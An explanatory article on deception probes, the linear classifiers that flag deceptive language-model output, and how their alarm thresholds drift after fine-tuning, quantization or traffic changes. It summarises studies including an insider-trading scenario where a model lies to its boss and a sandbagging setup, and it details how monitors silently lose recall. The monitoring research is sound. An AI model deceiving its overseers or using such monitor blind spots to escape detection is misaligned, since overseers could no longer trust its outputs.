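# How deception-probe alarm thresholds drift when the model or its traffic changes

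## What an alarm threshold is and how it can go wrong

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and produces a score. A higher score is a stronger sign that the model's output is deceptive. An operator picks a threshold, and every output that scores above it raises an alarm. Somebody then has to read the transcript, hold back the reply or run a slower check, so operators tend to choose a threshold with a low rate of false alarms, say 1% of honest outputs, and then leave it alone. Threshold drift is a change in the probe's error rates while the threshold stays the same. The operator may still believe that 1% of honest outputs raise an alarm when the true figure is 5%, or when it is 0.05% and the probe has stopped catching most deception.

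*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a system's systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and hallucinations. Researchers look for deception inside the model because the text may not reveal it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer, and that monitoring the output by reading it takes a lot of computation. A probe adds little, because it reads internal activity that the model computes anyway.

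### From activations to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. These are its activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries and there are 80 layers. No single entry need mean anything to a human reader, but many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space the entries span, and a linear probe relies on this. It takes the activations x of one token at one layer, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

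score = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Researchers find both by fitting a logistic regression to examples labelled honest or deceptive. This standard statistical method picks the weights so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. Many probes then apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The per-token probes in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms on language-model failures such as endless repetition, have this form. For a single token, the sigmoid makes no practical difference, because a higher raw score always gives a higher output.

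A reply has hundreds of tokens, each with its own value. The aggregation is the rule that combines these values into the one number that is compared with the threshold. Suppose four tokens get the values 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1. Their mean is 1.1 and their maximum is 4.0, so with a threshold of 2 the reply raises an alarm if the rule is the maximum but not if it is the mean. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by McKenzie and colleagues, compares these two rules with the last token's value, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average over a sliding window. Their probes look for conversations with serious real-world consequences rather than for deception, but deception probes require the same choice of rule. Below, "score" means the single number after aggregation.

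### The threshold and three ways to measure a probe

To choose a threshold, an operator runs the probe on a calibration set of benign examples and picks a score that only a target fraction of them exceed. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold lands near the tenth-highest score, as in one part of *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a study of probes for harmful prompts. This step uses no deceptive examples, which is convenient because benign text is plentiful and real deception is hard to find. However, it sets only the false-alarm rate and leaves the rate of missed deception unknown.

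That rate is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. The intended value, 1% here, is the nominal FPR, and the value measured later is the realized FPR. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* calls FPR the false-alarm rate, and *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes for harmful requests, calls it the false-block rate. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm.

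Papers most often lead with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

AUROC is therefore a poor way to judge an alarm, though it is a fair way to compare probes. At a nominal FPR of 1%, the alarm's threshold depends on the top 1% of benign scores. Those scores appear in only 1% of the pairs that AUROC counts, so increasing them, by any amount, can lower AUROC by at most 0.01.

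### The 2025 starting point

Most current work on deception probes builds on or disputes *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team monitored Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, and tried several kinds of probe. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, the comparison that matters for a threshold set on ordinary chat. The probes were about equally good at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones in the same scenarios.

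The researchers built two training sets. For the first, they took short factual statements and presented each one as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The words of the reply are identical in both versions, so the probe can only learn from what the instruction did to the activations. Natarajan and colleagues explain that the training also leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. In a sentence about the blue whale, the probe is trained on activations from before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears, so it cannot simply learn to recognise false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second set as simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive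 somebody.

The tests were much richer than the training data. In the insider-trading setting, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and, if it makes the trade anyway, must explain the trade to its boss. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split this setting into two versions, the model's first report and a later exchange in which the boss asks it to confirm that it used no inside information. In the sandbagging setting, the model is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others. A role-playing set consists of simple situations in which the model has an opportunity to lie.

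AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the evaluation sets. The researchers set the alarm threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identifies that chat as replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and describes the score as the mean over the reply's tokens. At this threshold, the reported recall on the role-playing set was 96%.

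This was a striking result for a probe trained on one-line facts, and it made a linear probe with a threshold set on benign chat the standard recipe. It should count only as a starting point. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold on pooled tokens instead of whole replies, and correcting this lowered the 96% to 73.2%. They also note the original paper's warning that the threshold was unstable in practice, since a change as small as reading a different layer could change recall substantially. Natarajan and colleagues add that such probes sometimes fire on fiction and harmless role-play. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model playing Alpha is deceiving anyone, since it may simply be acting out its assigned part. If so, recall in this setting would be a weak guide to recall on real deception.

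### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a good probe can have a bad alarm. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1, and deceptive scores follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. One benign case in a hundred scores above 2.326, so that is the threshold for a 1% FPR. The threshold lies 0.674 below the deceptive mean, and 75% of deceptive cases score above it. For the AUROC there is a standard formula, which *When Less is More* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, sets out:

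AUROC = Φ( (difference of the means) / √(sum of the squared spreads) )

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Here the formula gives Φ(3/√2), or 0.983.

If every benign and deceptive score rises by 0.5 while the threshold stays at 2.326, the FPR goes from 1% to 3.4% and recall from 75% to 88%. If every score falls by 0.5 instead, the FPR drops to 0.24% and recall to 57%. The AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases because the gap between the two groups doesn't change.

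At these rates, a service that handles 100,000 benign replies and 100 deceptive ones a day starts with 1,000 false alarms and 75 true ones daily. After the upward shift it has about 3,400 false alarms and 88 true ones, and the reviewers will notice within hours. After the downward shift it has about 240 false alarms and 57 true ones. The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement to the reviewers. Their queue is shorter and a larger share of the alarms are real, but nobody sees the 18 deceptive replies a day that used to raise an alarm and no longer do.

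Real scores are seldom this regular. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, almost the same as in the example. Two bell curves of equal spread with that AUROC would give a recall of about 71% at a 1% FPR and 79% at 2%, but the measured values were 18.9% and 56.8%. The comparison is rough because the study counted false alarms by single turns and detections by whole trajectories. Still, a gap this large suggests that some neutral turns score very high, or that many deceptive trajectories score only a little above the neutral turns. Recall can also rise steeply with FPR near the threshold. Here, doubling the permitted FPR tripled the recall, so even a slight drift would change what the alarm catches.

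### Offset and ranking loss

The shifts in the worked example are offsets, meaning that benign and deceptive scores move together. A model update could produce an offset by adding the same list of numbers d to the activations of every token. The new score of a token would be w·(x + d) + b, which is the old score plus w·d. Since w·d does not depend on the text, every token's score moves by the same amount, and so does every mean or maximum over tokens. The update therefore moves the probe's zero point without changing how well the probe separates deceptive text from benign text.

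After the upward shift, raising the threshold to 2.826 restores both the 1% FPR and the 75% recall, and the operator needs only benign examples to find that value. Resetting the threshold works in the same way after any change that keeps the scores in order, such as one that stretches them all by a fifth. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that such a change also leaves AUROC the same, because AUROC counts the pairs in the right order and a strictly increasing transformation doesn't alter the order of any pair. Checking the AUROC after an update will therefore not reveal the change.

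Moving the threshold cannot fully reverse ranking loss. Suppose the benign scores stay the same but the deceptive mean falls from 3 to 2, perhaps because the model now deceives in a way that the probe's weights pick up less well. The FPR is still 1%, so monitoring benign traffic does not reveal the problem, but recall falls from 75% to 37% and the AUROC falls to 0.921. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 would restore the old recall, but 9.2% of benign replies would then raise an alarm. No threshold gives both a 1% FPR and 75% recall, because the two groups' scores now overlap too much.

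Many real changes mix the two. If the benign scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows by a fifth, the FPR rises to 2.6%. Raising the threshold to bring it back to 1% lowers recall from 75% to 58%. This is one reason Shire and Kim track both the mean and the standard deviation of benign scores after an update. The last column of the table gives recall after the operator resets the threshold to a 1% FPR.

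| Change in the scores | FPR at 2.326 | Recall at 2.326 | AUROC | Recall after resetting to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Both groups up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Both groups down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Deceptive mean down by 1 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 | 37% |
| Benign spread up by a fifth | 2.6% | 75% | 0.973 | 58% |

The same distinction applies beyond probes. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a system that Meta uses to check stand-in measurements of all sorts. It separates constant bias, which should be subtracted, from poor ranking of cases, which requires retraining or replacing the measure.

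Deception probes can fail in this second way too. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the founding study's model, and tested it on sandbagging, where its AUROC was only 0.606. A probe trained directly on sandbagging examples from the same model reached 0.869, so the activations carried the information and the first probe was reading the wrong direction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their copy of the founding study's instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play characters such as a flat-earther, and placed true and false answers after the same character description. The AUROC was 0.438, which means that the true answers tended to score as more deceptive than the false ones, and moving the threshold could not produce a working alarm.

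### Three sources of drift

A change to the model can cause both kinds of damage. Developers fine-tune their models on new data, quantize them (store the weights with fewer bits, to save memory) and replace them with successors. Each of these steps alters the activations that a frozen probe, one whose weights have not been updated, takes as input. Shire and Kim isolate this cause by keeping the prompts and the probe fixed and changing only the model.

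The traffic can also change while the model stays the same. New users, longer documents and unfamiliar tasks bring kinds of benign text that were not in the calibration set, and the 1% false-positive rate was measured only on that set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. It found that thresholds set on curated prompts missed their false-positive budget on real users' prompts.

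Finally, the alarm unit can change, even if the model and its scores stay the same. The alarm unit is what false alarms are counted over, which can be a token, a response, a step or a whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which tests activation monitors for AI agents, separates how well a monitor ranks single records from its detection rate per alarm unit. A threshold that 99% of honest replies stay below may raise false alarms on more than 1% of honest fifty-step tasks, because each step is another chance to cross it.

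## Setting the first threshold

A threshold can be wrong from the start because the operator estimates it from a limited number of benign cases, and another equally good set would have given a different value. If the true false positive rate at the start is 1.6% instead of the intended 1%, a later measurement of 1.6% looks like drift even though the rate hasn't changed.

### How far off a threshold can be

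The operator runs the probe on m benign cases, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and takes the r-th highest as the threshold. For 1,000 cases and a nominal FPR of 1%, r is 10. Only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm.

To see how the true FPR varies, give every benign case a position between 0 and 1, equal to the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. Exactly 3% of benign traffic has a position below 0.03, 10% has a position below 0.1, and so on, so a randomly chosen case is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. Calibration amounts to dropping m random points on this line. The true FPR is the position of the r-th point from the left, and its distribution is known exactly:

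true FPR ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

The Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has mean r/(m + 1). With 1,000 cases and r = 10, the mean is almost exactly 1%, but the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.48% to 1.7%. The formula holds for any probe and any score distribution, provided no scores tie. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, credits the result to Vladimir Vovk. It also warns that the usual guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and its true rate will differ somewhat from that average.

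The table applies the formula to the worked example in the previous section, where honest scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and deceptive scores follow a bell curve with mean 3. Every row uses a target FPR of 1%.

| Benign cases | Threshold | True FPR, middle 95% | Recall over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.12% to 2.8% | 49% to 86% |
| 299 | highest score | 0.008% to 1.2% | 22% to 77% |
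| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.48% to 1.7% | 66% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.16% to 1.0% | 52% to 75% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.81% to 1.2% | 72% to 77% |

Precision depends mostly on r, the rank of the threshold, because the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√r. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, but its example has a 10% error rate, where r is about 100. The same relative precision at 1% takes 10,000 cases. *FARE* (2026), a study of a detector that checks which image generator made a picture, uses 10,000 cases and a nominal rate of 0.1%. This gives an r of 10, the same as 1,000 cases at 1%, so the 95% range for the true rate is one tenth as large, from 0.048% to 0.171%.

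Measurements on real data agree with the theory. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tests a detector for hidden marks in an AI agent's output, using 20 random splits of the data into 200 cases for calibration and 800 for testing. The target FPR was 5%. The measured rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. If all the cases were benign, the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, including the noise from testing on only 800 cases.

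Errors of this size can greatly change a deception probe's recall. The recall of the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* tripled between an FPR of 1% and 2%, and at 5% the probe caught all 37 falsified trajectories. If its threshold had been set on 1,000 independent neutral turns, its recall could have been anywhere from below 19% to near 50%, depending on which turns were sampled.

### The smallest usable calibration set

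Taking the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores as the threshold gives the right FPR on average, but the true rate is above 1% nearly half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them benign. For each data set, they picked the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the benign points exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

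Their remedy belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, an approach that puts a firm limit on one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. The operator chooses a limit α for the FPR and a small probability δ of breaking it. The true FPR exceeds α when fewer than r of the m points land to the left of α on the line. Each point lands there with probability α, so

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, r − 1

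where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The operator uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, the probability is about 46% for the tenth-highest score, 7% for the sixth-highest and 3% for the fifth-highest. An operator who wants 95% confidence must therefore use the fifth-highest. The price is lower recall, because the true FPR now averages only 0.5%. In the worked example, an FPR of 0.5% gives a recall of 66% instead of 75%.

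The strictest choice is r = 1, which makes the highest benign score the threshold. Only the term (1 − α)ᵐ is left in the sum. If even this is larger than δ, no score in the calibration set will do. Requiring (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 10% limit on the false-positive rate (α = 0.1) requires 29 benign cases. A 5% limit requires 59, a 1% limit 299, and a 0.1% limit 2,995. For small limits, the number required is about 3/α.

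Published calibration sets are sometimes smaller than this. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), which sets alarms for factory inspection, calculates what limit on the FPR 150 normal cases can support. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. The lowest limit that can be given with 95% confidence is about 2%. *Beyond AUROC* set one of its 1% thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 curated prompts, which would give at most 87% confidence that the FPR is below 1%.

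An alarm can meet the minimum and still be poor, as the second row of the table shows. With 299 cases, the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring benign case. If that case is an extreme outlier, the alarm will almost never go off, even for deceptive replies. The guarantee covers only the FPR, so an infinite threshold would satisfy it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies the rule to activation probes. For a probe that detects high-stakes requests, with 69 benign cases and a 5% limit, the rule set the threshold at the highest benign score. For a probe that predicts refusals, with 372 benign cases, it chose the 12th-highest score, whereas a plain 5% cut would have used about the 19th. A third setting had only 23 benign cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero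 would be misleading.

The paper credits the bound to the Neyman–Pearson work, but the arithmetic is much older than either. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) traces it to a 1941 paper by Wilks and says that the German nuclear safety institute introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Reactor analysts use it to bound the outcome of a simulated accident, and *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes the standard practice of using 59 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The number is also 59 for a 5% false-alarm limit.

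### What the bound assumes

The calibration cases must not come from the probe's training data. Tong and colleagues train the classifier on one part of the benign data and set the threshold on another. Training teaches a probe to give its benign training examples low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new text. The same problem, usually milder, occurs when an operator tries many layers and keeps the one that performs best on the calibration set.

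The cases must also be independent. Replies to the same prompt template tend to score alike, so the effective sample from a thousand replies to fifty templates may be closer to fifty, which is too small for any limit below about 6%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which tests monitors for hacking requests, accounts for this in its error bars by resampling 3,619 groups of related conversations instead of treating each conversation as separate.

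Tied scores do less harm. If several cases share the threshold score and only strictly higher scores raise an alarm, the FPR is lower than planned and the bound still holds, but the operator loses some recall. At a 1% setting in the cyber-misuse study, a language model monitor, Kimi K3, flagged 23 of 3,846 benign traces, when the budget allowed 38. The study attributes such gaps to ties between whole-number scores.

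Finally, future benign traffic must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and the model and probe must not change. If either condition fails, adding more calibration cases can't make up for it. A threshold set on a million Alpaca replies would have a precisely estimated FPR on Alpaca replies but an unknown FPR on legal contracts.

### Tokens or replies

A calibration set can satisfy all these conditions and still give the wrong threshold if the operator takes the percentile of the wrong values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made this error in their 2025 study. Their released code pooled the values of all tokens from all calibration replies and took the 99th percentile of the pool. It should have averaged the values within each reply and then taken the 99th percentile of those averages. Cooney and colleagues could match the published recall only by copying the error.

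Suppose a calibration set has 100 honest replies. Ninety-five have 200 tokens each, and every token has the value 0.5. The other five have four tokens each, and every token has the value 3. Only 20 of the 19,020 pooled tokens have the value 3, about one in a thousand, so the 99th percentile of the pool is 0.5. With the threshold there, all five short replies raise an alarm and the FPR is 5%. Using the 99th percentile of the 100 reply averages instead puts the threshold at 3, and none of the short replies raise an alarm. Pooling went wrong because it gave each long reply fifty times the weight of a short one, although a false alarm on either takes a reviewer about the same effort.

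Pooling can also set the threshold too high. If each of the 100 replies has 200 tokens, four with the value 5 and the rest with the value 0, then 2% of the pooled tokens have the value 5 and the pooled threshold is 5, although every reply averages 0.1. A deceptive reply would have to average more than 5 to raise an alarm, so the probe would miss nearly every deceptive reply.

In the 2025 study, pooling made the threshold too low. Correcting it reduced recall, which means the threshold rose, so the original alarm must have gone off on more than 1% of the calibration replies. Short replies with high averages, as in the first example, are one possible cause. The reported recall therefore depended on a step that most readers would have considered routine. Cooney and colleagues list fragile threshold calibration among the recurring problems in lie-detection research.

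They set their own thresholds using whole replies, again so that 1% of Alpaca replies score above the threshold. One of their probes scores the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They added the same question to every Alpaca reply before calibrating this probe, since scores from plain replies would not have been comparable. They did not calibrate a threshold for their fourth detector, a language model that grades transcripts from 0 to 10, and chose its cutoff of 8 by judgement.

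### Layer and averaging span

Recall can swing with the choice of layer, according to the 2025 paper, probably because the threshold depends on the most extreme 1% of benign scores. Probes at layers 22 and 23 have separate weights and different outliers among the benign replies. A handful of odd replies that only one of them scores high can move its threshold a long way, even if both probes rank most replies equally well.

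The choice of layer can greatly affect recall at a 1% FPR even when it has little effect on AUC, because AUC depends very little on the top 1% of benign scores. This is consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' comparison of 2,000 deception probes, in which the instruction used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, far more than the choice of layer or the rule for combining tokens.

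Newer probes depend less on a single layer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) read activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their simplest design trains one probe per layer and averages those that fit the training data well enough. They also often score a reply by asking the model whether it was truthful, inserting first "Yes" and then "No" as its answer, and taking the difference between the two probe scores. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out. This should make the threshold steadier, though the study measures the probes' overall accuracy and does not isolate that effect.

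The choice of which tokens to score also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits directions for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness at the last token of a text. Scoring the text by its highest-scoring token instead lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Using the mean over tokens sometimes did slightly better than using the last token, but not significantly. A direction learned at one position may therefore not work at every other position.

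For deception probes the effect can be larger. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe trained on role-played lies and averaged over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging answers, well below chance. A second probe, trained and scored on only the last four tokens, reached 0.577. Rewriting every answer as the same short sentence that kept only the chosen option raised the first probe's AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the second's to 0.385. Neither probe would be useful as an alarm, and these results come from one small model. But the same format change moved the two AUROCs in opposite directions, so a threshold is meaningful only for the layer, span and averaging rule used to set it. Changing any of these requires a new calibration, even if the model and its traffic stay the same.

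### Starting error or drift?

Suppose an operator sets a threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores. A month later, the operator checks 1,000 new benign replies and finds 20 false alarms instead of the expected ten. If the true FPR had started at exactly 1% and stayed there, the probability of 20 or more false alarms would be about 0.3%, and the operator would conclude that something had changed. But the starting rate was uncertain, and including that uncertainty raises the probability to about 3%. The operator would need to see about 25 false alarms for the probability to fall below 0.5%.

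The number of false alarms in this calculation follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration sample and the test sample. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses it to show that 14 false alarms among 75 benign cases in one of its agent tests were too many for an unlucky calibration set to explain. Many published error bars omit calibration uncertainty. The intervals in the cyber-misuse study, for instance, exclude uncertainty from both training and calibration.

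Small drifts are easy to miss for the same reason. In the worked example, an upward offset of 0.2 raises the FPR from 1% to 1.7%, but a threshold set on 1,000 calibration cases could have an FPR that high on the first day, even without drift. Before launch, an operator can measure the starting FPR more precisely by scoring a second set of benign cases at the same threshold. With 10,000 independent cases, the measurement is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The operator can then compare later measurements with that figure instead of the nominal 1%.

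## Fine-tuning and quantizing the monitored model

Even if an operator measures the starting FPR precisely, it may no longer hold once the developer updates the model. Fine-tuning and quantization both change the activations that a frozen probe takes as input, but they don't necessarily change its alarms, because a linear probe's score changes only when activations shift along the probe's weight vector.

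### How a weight change reaches the score

When an update adds d to a token's activations, the token's score changes by w·d. If d is the same for every text, all scores shift by the same amount. In practice d varies between texts, and the damage depends on how far the activations for honest and deceptive replies each move along w.

A two-dimensional example shows what can happen. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score equals the first entry. Honest replies are centered on (0, 0) and deceptive ones on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The scores therefore have the same distributions as in the earlier worked example, where a threshold of 2.326 gives a 1% FPR and 75% recall.

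An update that adds (0.5, 0) to every activation produces the upward offset from that example. An update that adds (0, 5) moves the activations ten times as far but changes no scores. If an update instead rotates all the activations by 48 degrees around the honest centre, the deceptive centre moves to (2, 2.24). It is still 3 units from the honest centre, but the probe registers only 2 of those units. This is the ranking loss from the earlier example, where recall fell to 37% and no threshold with a 1% FPR could restore it. A new probe whose weights point at the new deceptive centre would restore recall to 75%. A frozen probe can therefore suffer ranking loss even when the model still separates deception from honesty as clearly as before.

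Real activations have thousands of entries, so most movement is perpendicular to w and doesn't change the probe's score. If a shift is in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, only about an eightieth of its length lies along w on average (a mean absolute cosine of about 0.0125). The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the alarm.

### Low-rank adapters and coarser weights

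Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying activations by weight matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. Up to a fixed scale, it then uses

W′ = W + BA

B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. For an input h, the update changes the matrix's output by B(Ah), which is always a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B, so it can move the output in only 16 independent directions at that point in the network. But training determines those directions, and later layers may map one of them close to w, so a small adapter can cause a large drift.

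A developer can keep the adapter separate and apply it while the model runs, or merge it by adding BA to W once. The two methods give the same result apart from rounding.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. An 8-bit format such as INT8 has 256 values, and the 4-bit format NF4 has 16. GPTQ and AWQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit how much the rounding changes the model's output. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model's behaviour, all of these methods are meant to preserve it.

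QLoRA combines fine-tuning with quantization. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a study of models that update their own weights, describes QLoRA as freezing a base model in NF4 and training adapters in a 16-bit format. The study also notes that Apple serves a frozen 2-bit base model under swappable adapters. A single probe on such a base would have to read activations from a different model for each adapter.

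### Ranking after twelve routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of frozen probes under these updates, and it measures how well they still rank cases. It uses two small chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors, none of them for deception. The first monitor detects harmful prompts, and the second detects personal data such as names and account numbers. The third, a refusal monitor, distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. The fourth, built from synthetic templates, detects high-stakes requests.

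For each monitor, Duan trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt at six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different 85% of the training examples. Duan then kept the probes fixed and applied twelve updates to the models: five quantizations, three rank-16 LoRA adapters, merged versions of those three adapters, and a QLoRA safety adapter. The three LoRA adapters were trained on general instructions, safe refusals and removing personal data from text. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. For each combination, Duan compared AUROC on the same held-out prompts before and after the update.

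| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantized cells, 1.9% lost 0.05 or more. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since for any value from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells that lost at least that much stays under 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merged and separate adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the weight change, not from how the developer serves the adapter.

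The percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than the number of cells suggests. Duan gives a 95% interval of 47% to 60% for QLoRA, but all 240 QLoRA cells come from one safety adapter on each of two models. The 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters. Retraining the safety LoRA with three random seeds changed the median drop by at most 0.024. That rules out a single unusual run as the explanation, but it is little evidence about other training data. Comparing QLoRA's 54% with LoRA's 43% is also slightly unfair to QLoRA, because the LoRA figure averages over general, safety and privacy training. Still, Duan found QLoRA the most damaging of the twelve updates, although its NF4 base did little harm by itself.

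Results varied nearly as much between monitors as between updates. Each figure below pools all twelve updates, so a third of its cells come from quantized models that barely changed.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
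| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The refusal monitor stayed fairly stable even after the model was trained on refusals, so training on the behaviour a monitor watches does not always make it fail. Such training may have contributed to the personal-data monitor's failure, since two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to rewrite text containing personal data. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces a narrow, surface-level feature, such as the presence of an account number, more easily than a broad one, such as harmfulness.

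The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 of AUROC at the median but almost 12 points of recall at a 1% FPR. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have thought the update harmless. These recall figures are rough. Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, half of them benign where possible, and 30% were held out for testing, so each figure is based on about 150 benign prompts. A 1% FPR allows only one false alarm in a sample that size, so a single unusual benign prompt can change the measured recall substantially.

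Most of the signal that the frozen probes lost was still in the model. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. This is the rotation in the two-dimensional example, where the class difference turns away from w without shrinking. It is also why Duan could repair many of the frozen probes without new labels.

In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan compared probes that read the prompt with probes that read the model's response. After the updates, AUROC fell by 0.030 for the prompt probes and by 0.082 for the response probes. Deception probes normally read responses, so the main grid may understate their losses.

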